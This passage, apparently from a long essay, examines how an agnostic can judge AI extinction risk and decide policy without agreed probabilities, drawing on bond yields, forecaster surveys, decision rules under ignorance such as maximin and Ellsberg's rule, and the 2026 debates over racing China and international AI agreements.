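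The same limit applies to extinction, which matters a good deal for Cowen's dispute with the pessimists. Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance that nobody will be alive in thirty years. A bond that pays out then is worth 10% less to them, which raises its annual yield by only about 0.35 percentage points. Scott Alexander's 33% would add about 1.3 points, and a 50% chance would add 2.3. Real rates have moved by more than three points since the pandemic for other reasons. They are therefore good evidence that investors don't think extinction is nearly certain, but we can't tell from them whether investors put the chance at 1% or 10%.

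Good news about AI may not even raise interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi studied American government bonds around each of 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell most around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In a simple model, this would mean that investors had come to expect slower growth of consumption or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, including extinction. But Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations, and they can't tell from their data which is right. AI might enrich wealthy households, who save more of what they earn, or improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer.

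Theorists also disagree about how transformative AI would affect interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) assumes that people who are richer when AI arrives will control more of its labour, and finds that this prospect pushes rates up beforehand. In a model summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. Until economists know which model is closer to the truth, an agnostic still has to decide how to interpret interest rates.

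### Can an agnostic trust prices?

Cowen can say that people who claim to foresee a disaster should act on it, even if he doesn't trust markets or claim to foresee anything himself. This challenge tests their sincerity and is consistent with radical agnosticism. He would need a different argument if he wanted to use calm markets as evidence that AI is fairly safe, because he would then be relying on investors to know something about the long-run results of a radical technology.

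Hayek provides the best argument for relying on markets. In a 1945 essay, he argued that prices bring together knowledge scattered among many people, so a market can respond to facts that few of its members know. This requires that somebody know those facts. If, as Cowen says, no one is good at predicting the long-term results of radical technologies, prices can only combine guesses. Keynes's 1937 list of unknowable matters even includes the rate of interest twenty years ahead. The historian Niall Ferguson found that although people had talked about a European war for years, London bond prices hardly reacted to the danger until late July 1914, days before the war began.

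An agnostic can take market prices seriously only if their agnosticism is about specific scenarios and not about broad outcomes such as growth, which investors may be able to judge without knowing the details.

People can bet directly on some of those outcomes, though nobody could settle a bet on extinction. In August 2026, Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* published the terms of a wager on whether American output per person, after inflation, will grow by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and a partner. The bet is fair if the chance is 20%, so presumably one side thinks the chance is higher and the other thinks it is lower. This doesn't give an agnostic an agreed probability, but it shows her that informed people will risk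 large sums on either side of 20%.

### How far apart the experts are

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, collected well-known people's estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and Pethokoukis (2025) reproduces their summary in *The economics of AI apocalypse*. The computer scientist Yann LeCun puts the chance at 0%, Geoffrey Hinton at about 50%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, at almost 100%. The heads of leading AI companies have estimated about 10 to 25%. Some of the spread may arise because these people had different dates and kinds of catastrophe in mind, but that hardly explains the gap between LeCun and Yudkowsky.

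The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament removed much of that ambiguity by asking everyone the same questions. These were the estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | A quarter were at or below | Median | A quarter were at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI specialists | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The participants spent months on the tournament, and the organisers offered money for persuading others, but the organisers reported that "few minds were changed", including among the most active participants. The institute then brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't, to read each other's arguments and look for the source of their disagreement. The worried group's median ended at 20% and the sceptics' at 0.12%. Much of the gap came from differences in outlook that went well beyond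 AI, such as how quickly the world usually changes.

People who stay this far apart after long discussion can't all be reading the evidence well, and an outsider has no obvious way to tell who is. She can't simply follow the people with the best records, because past accuracy had no clear link with estimates of the risk. If she averages the estimates, she still has to choose whose to include. The specialists know more about AI, but many may have entered the field because they already thought it would change the world. The superforecasters have better records on other subjects but did worse at predicting AI's progress.

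The agnostic could instead adopt the whole range as an imprecise credence. The middle half of the specialists gives a range of 0.25% to 12%. This excludes both certainty that all will be well and Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom, so she would have a view, although the top of the range is 48 times the bottom.

### Are the numbers worth anything?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore these estimates. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2024, they say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction by AI.

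The inductive way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases, as an insurer does when it estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of other drivers in the same city. The insurer's choice of drivers makes little difference, but a forecast about AI depends heavily on which cases are counted as similar. Forecasters have used the extinction of animals, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents, and Narayanan and Kapoor say none of these shows whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine. Alexander's two records, of inventions and of early human species, have the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that no event has a perfect set of comparisons and that the difference between AI and other events is one of degree. So past cases might still justify a very wide range of probabilities, but not a figure precise enough to decide a close policy question.

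The deductive way is to calculate the risk from a theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests also help them estimate how large an impact would ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

People have built models anyway, and the results depend heavily on how they handle their own uncertainty. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, allows for uncertainty of several orders of magnitude and arrives at a best estimate of about 1.6%, far below Joe Carlsmith's later figure of more than 10%. Such gaps can arise from the choice of average. Suppose you think the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 19.9%. The ordinary average is 10%, but the geometric mean, the square root of the two figures multiplied together,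 is only 1.4%. For a single decision the ordinary average is the right one, because it is your overall chance of disaster. But two people who both held these beliefs could report 10% and 1.4%, and someone who saw only those figures might think they disagreed about AI.

The remaining way is to trust a forecaster's judgement without an explanation, as people trust a doctor with a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor call such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers", and argue that no record could show who judges very small risks well. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts before the first could be 95% sure of scoring better on a standard measure.

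They are right that we can learn little about very small risks from an ordinary track record, but the number is so large because hardly any events in their example are rare. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 500 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly, none of them will happen. If the 1% forecasts were correct, the chance of seeing none would be less than 1%, so the record would be strong evidence of the mistake. The real obstacle is finding 500 events that are similar enough to an AI catastrophe, which is the inductive problem again.

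They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to work on its safety, and under some scoring rules a forecaster who calls something impossible faces an unlimited penalty if it happens. Because they put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict freedom, they leave aside reasons why the estimates might be too low. They think a democratic state should not limit what people may do because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

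Narayanan and Kapoor's best argument concerns what governments may do more than what anyone should believe. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, in a comment on their essay at AI Snake Oil, asks how they can be confident of that if forecasts of the risk are so unreliable. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and he asks for policies that also help if it is high. Another reader points out that a government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which it can't learn from an overall probability of doom. This counts against both the pessimists' figures and Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim about restrictions.

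Defenders of forecasting add that officials who refuse to use numbers still have to judge how likely things are, and that nobody can check a vague judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They support forecasts of nearer and better-defined events, such as AI's effects on jobs, where forecasters can build a track record. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they repeated that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, and proposed making society more resilient instead.

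Their burden of proof is reasonable for a ban on AI development, which would deprive many people of something they value. It is harder to justify for cheap measures such as requiring companies to report dangerous failures. A town can require smoke alarms in hotels without an agreed probability of fire, though it would need much better evidence to close the hotels.

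## How can one choose without probabilities?

An agnostic who can't get an agreed probability from investors or experts may still have to choose, and people choose differently when they don't know the odds. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, the American economist Daniel Ellsberg (1961) asked people to imagine two urns, each containing 100 red and black balls. One has 50 of each colour, and they know nothing about the mix in the other. They win $100 if they draw the colour they bet on. Most people didn't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but they preferred to draw from the urn with the known mix whichever colour they bet on. Many still preferred that urn when it held only 49 balls of their colour. Ellsberg collected these answers informally, but John Chipman had found much the same in a nearly identical experiment.

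No probability can explain these choices. Someone who would rather bet on red in the known urn seems to think red is less than 50% likely in the unknown one. If she would also rather bet on black in the known urn, she seems to think the same about black. But every ball is red or black, so the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

This was a problem for the statistician Leonard Savage, who had argued in 1954 that a rational person always acts as if she gave every event a probability and chose the option with the highest expected utility. Expected utility is expected value with each result measured by how much it matters to the person rather than by its value in money. Savage's argument relies on the sure-thing principle: if two options have the same result in some case, that case should not affect the choice between them.

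Ellsberg tested this principle with an urn of 30 red balls and 60 that were black or yellow in an unknown mix. People often preferred a $100 bet on red to one on black. He then changed both bets so that they also paid $100 on yellow, and many of the same people switched to black, because they knew that 60 of the 90 balls would now win. Yellow pays the same under both bets, so by Savage's principle it shouldn't have affected the choice. Some people obeyed the principle. Others broke it and, after thinking it over, decided "to satisfy their preferences and let the axioms satisfy themselves", as the economist Paul Samuelson had put it. Savage was among those who wanted to keep choices that broke the principle.

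One objection to preferring the known urn is that tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on gives you exactly a 50% chance of winning from the unknown urn, whatever is in it. Ellsberg avoided this by not letting people choose the colour, and he noted that the option of tossing a coin might change their answers. The objection has less force for a new technology, because the coin toss helps only when there are two bets, one of which wins whenever the other loses. A government deciding whether to develop AI has no such pair to choose between.

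### Four rules for complete ignorance

Economists and statisticians have proposed several rules for people who have no probabilities at all. Suppose a country must decide what to do about a technology that may turn out to be benign, mixed or disastrous. These payoffs are invented, and measure how good or bad each result would be:

| | Benign | Mixed | Disastrous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 100 | 40 | −50 |
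| Go slowly | 60 | 25 | −20 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The oldest rule, which goes back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, applies the principle of indifference by giving each state of the world equal weight, then selects the option with the highest average. Going ahead averages (100 + 40 − 50)/3 = 30, going slowly about 22 and stopping 0, so under this rule the country should go ahead. If a disaster after going ahead scored −80 instead of −50, the average for going ahead would fall to 20, and the country should go slowly.

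Under maximin, a rule the statistician Abraham Wald developed, you choose the option whose worst result is least bad. The worst results are −50, −20 and, for stopping, 0, so the country should stop. Cowen would dispute the table's bottom row, since he thinks the old stability will end whatever anyone does. If stopping scored −30 in every state, the country should go slowly under maximin.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks maximin is a terrible rule. He imagines offering you a deal in which you owe him a penny if a bag contains a red tetrahedron marked "R.H.S." in green, and otherwise he gives you a million pounds. Under maximin you should refuse, because you might lose the penny. This is a strong objection to using the rule everywhere, but it is persuasive partly because we know that hardly any bags contain such an object. A defender of maximin can reply that the rule is only for people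 who have no such knowledge, though it is hard to think of a real decision where people have none.

Savage discussed a less pessimistic rule, minimax regret, in 1951. An option's regret in a given state is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Regret | Benign | Mixed | Disastrous | Largest |
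|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Go slowly | 40 | 15 | 20 | 40 |
| Stop | 100 | 40 | 0 | 100 |

Under this rule, the country should go slowly. Unlike maximin, the rule counts a missed benefit as a loss, which is why stopping does so badly. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommends it for elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards, and says that policy analysts at RAND, an American research institute, use it often. That is a realistic explanation of its appeal, but a decision that avoids blame is not always a good one.

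Leonid Hurwicz, who later shared a Nobel prize in economics, proposed a compromise in February 1951. You choose a weight between 0 and 1 for optimism, multiply each option's best payoff by that weight and its worst payoff by the remainder, and add the two. With an optimism weight of *a*, going ahead scores

100*a* − 50(1 − *a*) = 150*a* − 50,

and going slowly scores 80*a* − 20. Stopping always scores 0. If *a* is below 0.25, the country should stop. Between 0.25 and about 0.43 it should go slowly, and above that it should go ahead. The rule is equivalent to maximin when *a* is 0. Nothing in the table helps the country choose *a*, so Hurwicz's rule mainly shows how optimistic someone has to be to prefer each option.

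### Why no rule has every attractive property

If one of these rules were clearly best, an agnostic could simply use it. The mathematician John Milnor tested all four against ten conditions in *Games Against Nature* (1951), which he published in a book in 1954, and he showed that no rule can meet them all. Three of the conditions cause most of the trouble:

| | Splitting a state in two changes nothing | A new option doesn't reorder the old ones | The same bonus for every option in one state changes nothing |
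|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Minimax regret | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximin | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hurwicz's rule | Yes | Yes | No |

The country's decision shows why each failure matters. Suppose an adviser splits the disastrous state into two, one where criminals misuse the technology and one where its makers lose control of it, with the same payoffs in both. With equal weights on the four states, going ahead averages 10 and going slowly averages 11.25, so the country should now go slowly. If the adviser lists five kinds of disaster, the country should stop, even though nobody has learned anything about the technology in either case.

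Suppose someone proposes a crash programme that would score 130, 40 and −100. Its largest regret is 100, so nobody using minimax regret would choose it. But it raises the best payoff in the benign state to 130, which increases the largest regret from going slowly from 40 to 70. The largest regret from going ahead is still 50, so under this rule the country should now go ahead instead of going slowly, even though it would never choose the added programme.

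For maximin, suppose other governments promise help worth 60 if disaster strikes, whichever option the country chose. The payoffs in that state become 10 for going ahead, 40 for going slowly and 60 for stopping. Across all states, the worst results are now 10, 25 and 0 respectively, so under maximin the country should go slowly instead of stopping. Yet in every state the gaps between the options are the same as before. A cautious person might still find the switch sensible, since the promise removes the loss she feared most, but the payoffs are already supposed to reflect how much each loss matters.

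If the list of options is settled, someone with a single decision to make can fairly defend minimax regret by saying she needn't care how the rule would treat options she doesn't have. In policy, the list is rarely settled, and officials who know their colleagues use the rule could propose extravagant programmes just to make moderate ones look too cautious.

Nor can she escape by letting the rules vote. In the country's case, a majority of equal weights, minimax regret and maximin would support going slowly over either alternative. But suppose three other options have these payoffs:

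| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 120 | −30 |
| B | 50 | 50 | −10 |
| C | 0 | 100 | −20 |

Suppose the equal-weights rule, maximin, and Hurwicz's rule with an optimism weight of 0.25 each get one vote. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

Hurwicz found a further restriction, which Kenneth Arrow helped him refine. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified proof that a completely ignorant person who accepts some plausible conditions must judge each option only by its best and worst results. Going ahead scores −50, 40 or 100, depending on the state. It can't be worse than an option that scores −50, −50 and 100, or better than one that scores −50, 100 and 100. But if splitting or merging states makes no difference, both of these options reduce to −50 in one state and 100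 in another. If it also makes no difference which state is which, the two are equally good, and going ahead must be exactly as good as they are. The middle score therefore doesn't matter, whether it is 40 or 99.

That is hard to accept, and the post's author, who admires Hurwicz's approach, calls the result too restrictive. As a reader explains in a comment on the post, if you refuse to assign probabilities, you have no principled way to decide how much the middling results should count.

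Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, uses a newer version of Milnor's result to defend equal weights. Critics reject that rule because splitting a state can change its answer, and Gustafsson argues that this is true of every plausible rule. His proof needs only three options:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 1 |
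| Y | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose splitting or merging states makes no difference. X and Y each score the same in state 2 as in state 3, so we can merge those states. X then scores 2 and 1 while Y scores 1 and 2, and somebody who has no reason to think either state more likely should be indifferent between them. She should also be indifferent between Y and Z, because swapping states 1 and 3 turns one into the other. If X is as good as Y and Y is as good as Z, X must be as good as Z. But Z is never worse than X and is better in state 2, so she should prefer Z.

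We have to give up one of these assumptions. People who use maximin or Hurwicz's rule give up the preference for Z, since X and Z have the same best and worst results. Gustafsson thinks it is more reasonable to accept that how we divide up states matters. He considers treating two states as different whenever some possible option would have different results in them, but admits this would probably produce an enormous number of states. So giving states equal weights may be no worse than the rival rules, but people who do so still have to decide how many kinds of disaster to count.

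### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Ellsberg noticed that none of these rules explains how people bet on his urns. All the bets have the same best and worst results, so people who used maximin, minimax regret or Hurwicz's rule would be indifferent between them. He thought the rules failed because they were designed for complete ignorance, which is rare. People who bet on the urn of three colours know that a third of the balls are red. They can't settle on one probability for black, but they can rule out anything above two thirds.

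The country may also know enough to rule some probabilities out. Let *p* be the probability of disaster, and split the rest equally between the benign and mixed states. The expected payoff from going ahead is then

70(1 − *p*) − 50*p* = 70 − 120*p*,

and from going slowly it is 42.5 − 62.5*p*.

| Probability of disaster | Go ahead | Go slowly | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58 | 36.25 | 0 |
| 30% | 34 | 23.75 | 0 |
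| 50% | 10 | 11.25 | 0 |
| 80% | −26 | −7.5 | 0 |

If the country had an exact probability, it would go ahead below about 48%, go slowly between 48% and 68%, and stop above 68%. An agnostic whose credence is imprecise has a set of probabilities instead, and needs some way of choosing when the set includes values from more than one of these ranges.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility in 1989. Under their rule, you find each option's lowest expected utility across the probabilities in your set, then choose the option whose lowest is highest. Here the lowest always comes at the highest probability of disaster, so the country should go ahead if its upper limit is 30%, go slowly if it is 50%, and stop if it is 80%.

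This rule explains Ellsberg's bets. A $100 bet on the known urn is worth $50. If you think the share of red balls in the other urn is between 40% and 60%, a $100 bet on red there is worth only $40 at worst, and so is a bet on black. Gilboa and Schmeidler also showed that anyone who accepts a weaker set of conditions than Savage's will choose as if using the rule. They kept a limited form of the condition that Ellsberg's bettors break, and added that people may like to hedge when they don't know the odds.

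The rule's weakness is that it depends only on the gloomiest probability in the set. It requires the country to choose the same way whether it puts the chance of disaster between 0 and 80% or between 79 and 80%, though it has far more reason for hope in the first case. A committee following the rule would have to defer to a single pessimist even if its other hundred members were optimistic.

Ellsberg had suggested a less extreme rule, which takes a weighted average of an option's expected value on the best estimate of the probabilities and its lowest expected value across a range of reasonable ones. The more confident you are in your best estimate, the more weight it gets. Suppose the country's best estimate of disaster is 30% and its range is 10 to 80%. It should stop if it gives its best estimate a weight below 0.24, go slowly if the weight is between 0.24 and about 0.64, and go ahead if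 the weight is higher. As evidence accumulates, the weight should rise, and the country should come to act like anyone who trusts their probabilities.

Ellsberg says his rule will often favour what people already do over an innovation, because they know less about how likely the innovation is to succeed. In the example, stopping scores 0 whatever the probabilities are, so the rule doesn't penalise it for our ignorance of them. He adds that people can be wrong to feel sure about familiar activities, which may carry risks they have overlooked. This is a serious worry for anyone who assumes that stopping is certain to score 0.

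Some philosophers and statisticians, including Peter Walley, prefer a more permissive rule called maximality. You rule out an option only if a single alternative has a higher expected value at every probability in your set, and you may choose anything that remains. If the country puts the chance of disaster between 10% and 50%, it can rule out stopping, because going slowly is better throughout that range. It may still go ahead or go slowly, since going ahead is better at the low end and going slowly is better at the high end. If its range is 10% to 80%, it can't rule out any of the three.

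Maximality reflects ignorance better than the other rules, because it never forces someone to prefer an option when her evidence doesn't support the preference. But it may often leave her without advice. She may also go ahead one year and stop the next without having learned anything, which an observer would find hard to tell from confusion. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) makes a related point about AI models that learn from people's choices. If developers force people to choose between two answers they can't rank, those people may choose differently when they see the same pair again, and the model will treat them as less than rational.

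### Turning down a sure gain

Elga's 2010 argument against imprecise credences starts from this permissiveness. In his example, someone turns down two bets that together guarantee a gain of £5. A town could face the same problem. Suppose it can spend £10 million on retraining office workers, which will return £25 million if AI takes over most local office work and nothing otherwise. It can also spend £10 million on a new office park, which will return £25 million if AI doesn't take over that work and nothing if it does. Either project alone would gain the town £15 million or lose it £10 million, but doing both would gain it £5 million for certain.

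The council thinks there is a 10 to 80% chance that AI will take over the work. At 10%, retraining has an expected loss of £7.5 million and the office park an expected gain of £12.5 million. At 80%, retraining has an expected gain of £10 million and the office park an expected loss of £5 million. If the council considers each project separately, maximality permits it to turn down both and forgo the certain £5 million gain from doing both. A council with an exact probability would always do at least one, because it would build the office park if the probability was below 60% and pay for retraining if it was above 40%. Elga concluded that rational people must have exact credences.

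As with the bets, the council can avoid the loss by deciding on both projects together, since maximality then rules out refusing both. Elga thinks this solution is inadequate. Suppose the council has already turned down retraining. The office park has the same costs and prospects as it would for a neighbouring town that never considered retraining, so Elga asks why the council must accept it if the neighbour may refuse.

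One answer is that the council, unlike the neighbour, made a plan. People often have good reason to stick to a plan that no longer looks best, such as a plan to save money. But this answer requires the council to remember its past choices and treat them as binding, even though they no longer affect what it stands to gain or lose.

Maxmin expected utility provides another answer. A council that uses it and looks ahead will see that if it pays for retraining, it will then build the office park, because the park turns a possible loss into a sure gain of £5 million. If it turns down retraining, it will also turn down the park and get nothing. So it pays for retraining. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele replied to Elga in 2014 that his assumptions were too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable series of choices. This example supports them, but looking ahead helps only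 with some decision rules, and only for people who can foresee their later choices. Two departments that decide in different years without consulting each other could still miss out on the £5 million.

Looking ahead can also lead someone who uses maxmin expected utility to accept a worse deal. Suppose a ball is drawn from the earlier urn, with 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow ones. You win $100 if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, you are told so and can then bet on red or black, again to win $100. Before the draw, the better plan is to bet on black, since 60 of the 90 balls would then win. But once you hear that the ball isn't yellow, you will bet on red, because the chance of red is at least a third, while the chance of black could be zero. Knowing this in advance, you would accept a deal that pays only $99 on black or yellow and leaves you no later choice, even though waiting and betting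 on black would pay $100 in the same cases.

Gustafsson uses an argument of this general kind in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* to defend a condition that Ellsberg's bettors violate. It is a better argument against maxmin expected utility than the complaint that the rule is too pessimistic, because the person who follows the rule ends up with less by her own standards. She can avoid the loss by deciding to bet on black and sticking to that plan, which is the same remedy the council needed. If she can't keep to a plan, she has a practical reason to act on an exact probability, even if her evidence doesn't support one.

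### An attitude to loss

A country that puts the chance of disaster at 10 to 80% could reasonably stop, go slowly or go ahead. It will stop if it considers only the worst end of the range, and go ahead if it considers only the best end. If it uses Ellsberg's rule, it may go slowly. Countries could choose differently even if they agreed on all the evidence and payoffs, so ignorance about the technology can't explain the difference. They differ in how much they are willing to give up to avoid a loss, and minimax regret differs from maximin mainly in what it counts as a loss.

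Ellsberg imagines a follower of Savage objecting that the probabilities already account for the worst possibilities, so giving those possibilities extra weight counts them twice. "Stop asking irrelevant questions and whining about how little you really know," this critic says. Ellsberg's cautious person replies that she would back her best guess if they were betting pennies, but when the stakes are high she also wants to know how much she could lose if the guess is bad. The critic is right that nobody could infer her true probabilities from her choices. But that is no reason for her to trust a guess she has little evidence for, and Ellsberg knew of no proof that her caution would make her do worse in the long run.

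Her attitude still needs a defence when she is choosing for other people. She can take whatever risks she likes with her own savings, but a government's decision to go ahead or stop affects everyone. The fact that nobody can foresee the results is no more a reason to choose an optimism weight of 0.5 than one of 0.2. A company that would keep much of the gain and bear little of the loss will readily accept the higher weight on everyone's behalf.

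## Does ignorance favour going ahead or holding back?

People who agree that nobody knows where AI is heading still give governments opposite advice. On 29 November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about companies that use AI to build their next models. The institute called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, in a passage Burnham read to a committee of MPs the next day (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, the institute also warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and Burnham asked other countries to agree on safeguards. Cowen claims to know even less about the future than the institute does, yet he wants to go ahead with developing AI.

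Ignorance alone doesn't favour either going ahead or holding back. Someone who had no idea what would follow from building AI quickly would also have no idea what would follow from building it slowly, so supporters of either policy have to add something they claim to know.

### Must everyone board the plane?

Cowen adds four premises in his Marginal Revolution post: the old stability is ending anyway, AI's benefits are large, China would lead if America held back, and no international agreement is available. He relies mainly on the first to answer the objection about boarding a plane that may not land, since he thinks nobody can stay on the ground.

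Zvi Mowshowitz replied that if he had to fly eventually, he would build a different plane, and that if everyone on Earth had to board one some day, he would get to work on airplane safety. This is a good answer, because having to board eventually doesn't mean people should board now. Even a close deadline can still leave time for precautions. Cowen needs to show both that change is coming and that there is little time to prepare.

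Cowen's first premise also depends on the others. He is sure that the long period without radical technological change is ending, but he expects AI to end it. Building AI more slowly would prolong that period, so its end is not a separate reason to build AI quickly. Cowen could reply that no country can slow AI down alone, because others would carry on. That may be true, but then his case depends on China carrying on and diplomacy failing to prevent it.

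Large benefits are a reason to build AI at some point, but they count against a delay only to the extent that the delay reduces them. If the benefits would otherwise last 500 years, waiting five years gives up 1% of them. The wait is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing everything by more than about one percentage point. But a patient loses everything if she dies during those five years of a disease that AI could have cured. How to weigh her interests against those of later generations is a moral question, and people could disagree about the answer even if they knew exactly what AI would do.

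Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks stopping and rushing ahead are not the only options. In For Our Posterity he compares the choice with the early argument over covid, when one camp wanted to lock down forever and the other wanted to let the virus spread. Developing vaccines as fast as possible, with masks and voluntary distancing in the meantime, was better than either. He wants a similar approach to AI, with a huge research effort on controlling it and independent checks on powerful models before companies release them. He also recalls that people quickly went from denying the danger of covid to calling it inevitable, and that both beliefs served as reasons to do nothing.

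Cowen rejected both extremes over covid, as Aschenbrenner acknowledges, and supports research on alignment, so the two may disagree less about AI than their essays suggest. But covid vaccines arrived within a year, while Aschenbrenner says that research on controlling AI is not on course to succeed. If no method of control is ready when a company wants to release a dangerous model, someone still has to choose between waiting and going ahead.

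### Would China lead instead?

Mowshowitz accepts that rivalry could justify a terrible risk. He imagines a case where humanity has a 50% chance of dying if America builds advanced AI quickly and a 75% chance if China builds it instead. He doesn't endorse these figures, but he grants that America might then have no better choice than to go ahead with a heavy heart.

The figures leave out a careful American programme. Suppose it would carry a 20% risk, but that slowing down might hand the lead to China. If the chance of that is *x*, the total risk from being careful is

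20%(1 − *x*) + 75%*x* = 20% + 55%*x*,

which is below 50% as long as *x* is less than about 55%. If care would only reduce the American risk to 40%, slowing down makes sense only if *x* is below about 29%. So it isn't enough for Cowen to say that China might get ahead. He has to say how likely that is and how much difference it would make, and these are predictions about the medium term, which he says nobody is good at making for radical technologies.

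He could answer that rivalry between states is much older than AI and that people understand it better. That seems reasonable, but then pessimists can use familiar patterns too, such as accidents with new weapons.

The size of America's lead also matters. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, thought China was "probably many years behind" in developing its own chips, but still wanted American companies to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. If he is right, America may be able to spend some time on safety without losing first place. But a country far behind in chips can still be close behind in models, and Bessent was defending his own government's export policy.

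### Could governments agree?

In 2023 Cowen saw no prospect of international cooperation on AI, because governments couldn't even revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine. Events in the autumn of 2026 tested this view.

In September, America and China set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about incidents. Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans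 in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Three days before the meeting, America had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

Wider agreements were less advanced. At a summit in Barbados in late November, the UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, was still asking countries to start discussing a common framework, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts the G20 in November 2027. Its aims include open reporting of risks by developers and checks by independent experts, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). However, the US planned to press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (2026).

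Cowen was therefore too pessimistic about cooperation in general, but so far he has been right about the kind that would matter most to his argument, since none of these agreements or proposals limits how powerful a system anyone may build, or how soon. But some of the obstacles are the US government's own decisions. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so Americans who urge their government to go ahead because no agreement is possible are relying partly on its refusal to make one. Mowshowitz adds that assuming a deal is impossible makes the race faster and less safe.

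Aschenbrenner has a better reason for doubting that countries could agree to stop. He argues that arms control lasts when nobody can gain much by cheating. After the cuts of the 1980s, America and the Soviet Union still had thousands of nuclear weapons each, so building a few more in secret would have made little difference. Better chips and algorithms make powerful AI easier to build every year, so if today's leaders stopped, someone else could soon overtake them. This is a serious objection to a long halt, but a much weaker one to an agreement to report accidents or share testing methods, because a country that broke such an agreement would gain far less.

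### The argument from ruin

Those who want to hold back also need more than ignorance. Some rely on a precautionary principle, and Taleb, Read and colleagues defend one of the strictest in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). Under it, people who suspect that an action could severely harm the public should not take it unless they are nearly certain it is safe, and whoever proposes the action must provide the proof. Taleb and colleagues apply this only to ruin, meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system, such as human extinction. They leave smaller dangers to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

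One argument for holding back is that small risks add up. Taking a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin once may look reasonable, but taking it 10,000 times gives a 63% chance of ruin, and someone who keeps taking it will eventually be ruined. This is a good reply to people who judge each new technology separately. But ruin isn't inevitable if the risk shrinks quickly enough as people learn. If the first step carries a 1% risk and each later step carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 2% however many steps there are.

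Their other argument is that ruin lasts forever, so the loss is infinite, and any probability above zero of an infinite loss outweighs every finite gain. But this makes all risks of ruin equally bad. Cutting the chance of extinction from 50% to 1% would leave the expected loss infinite, so the calculation gives no reason to do so. To explain why 1% is better, we have to compare the probabilities, which an agnostic hoped to avoid.

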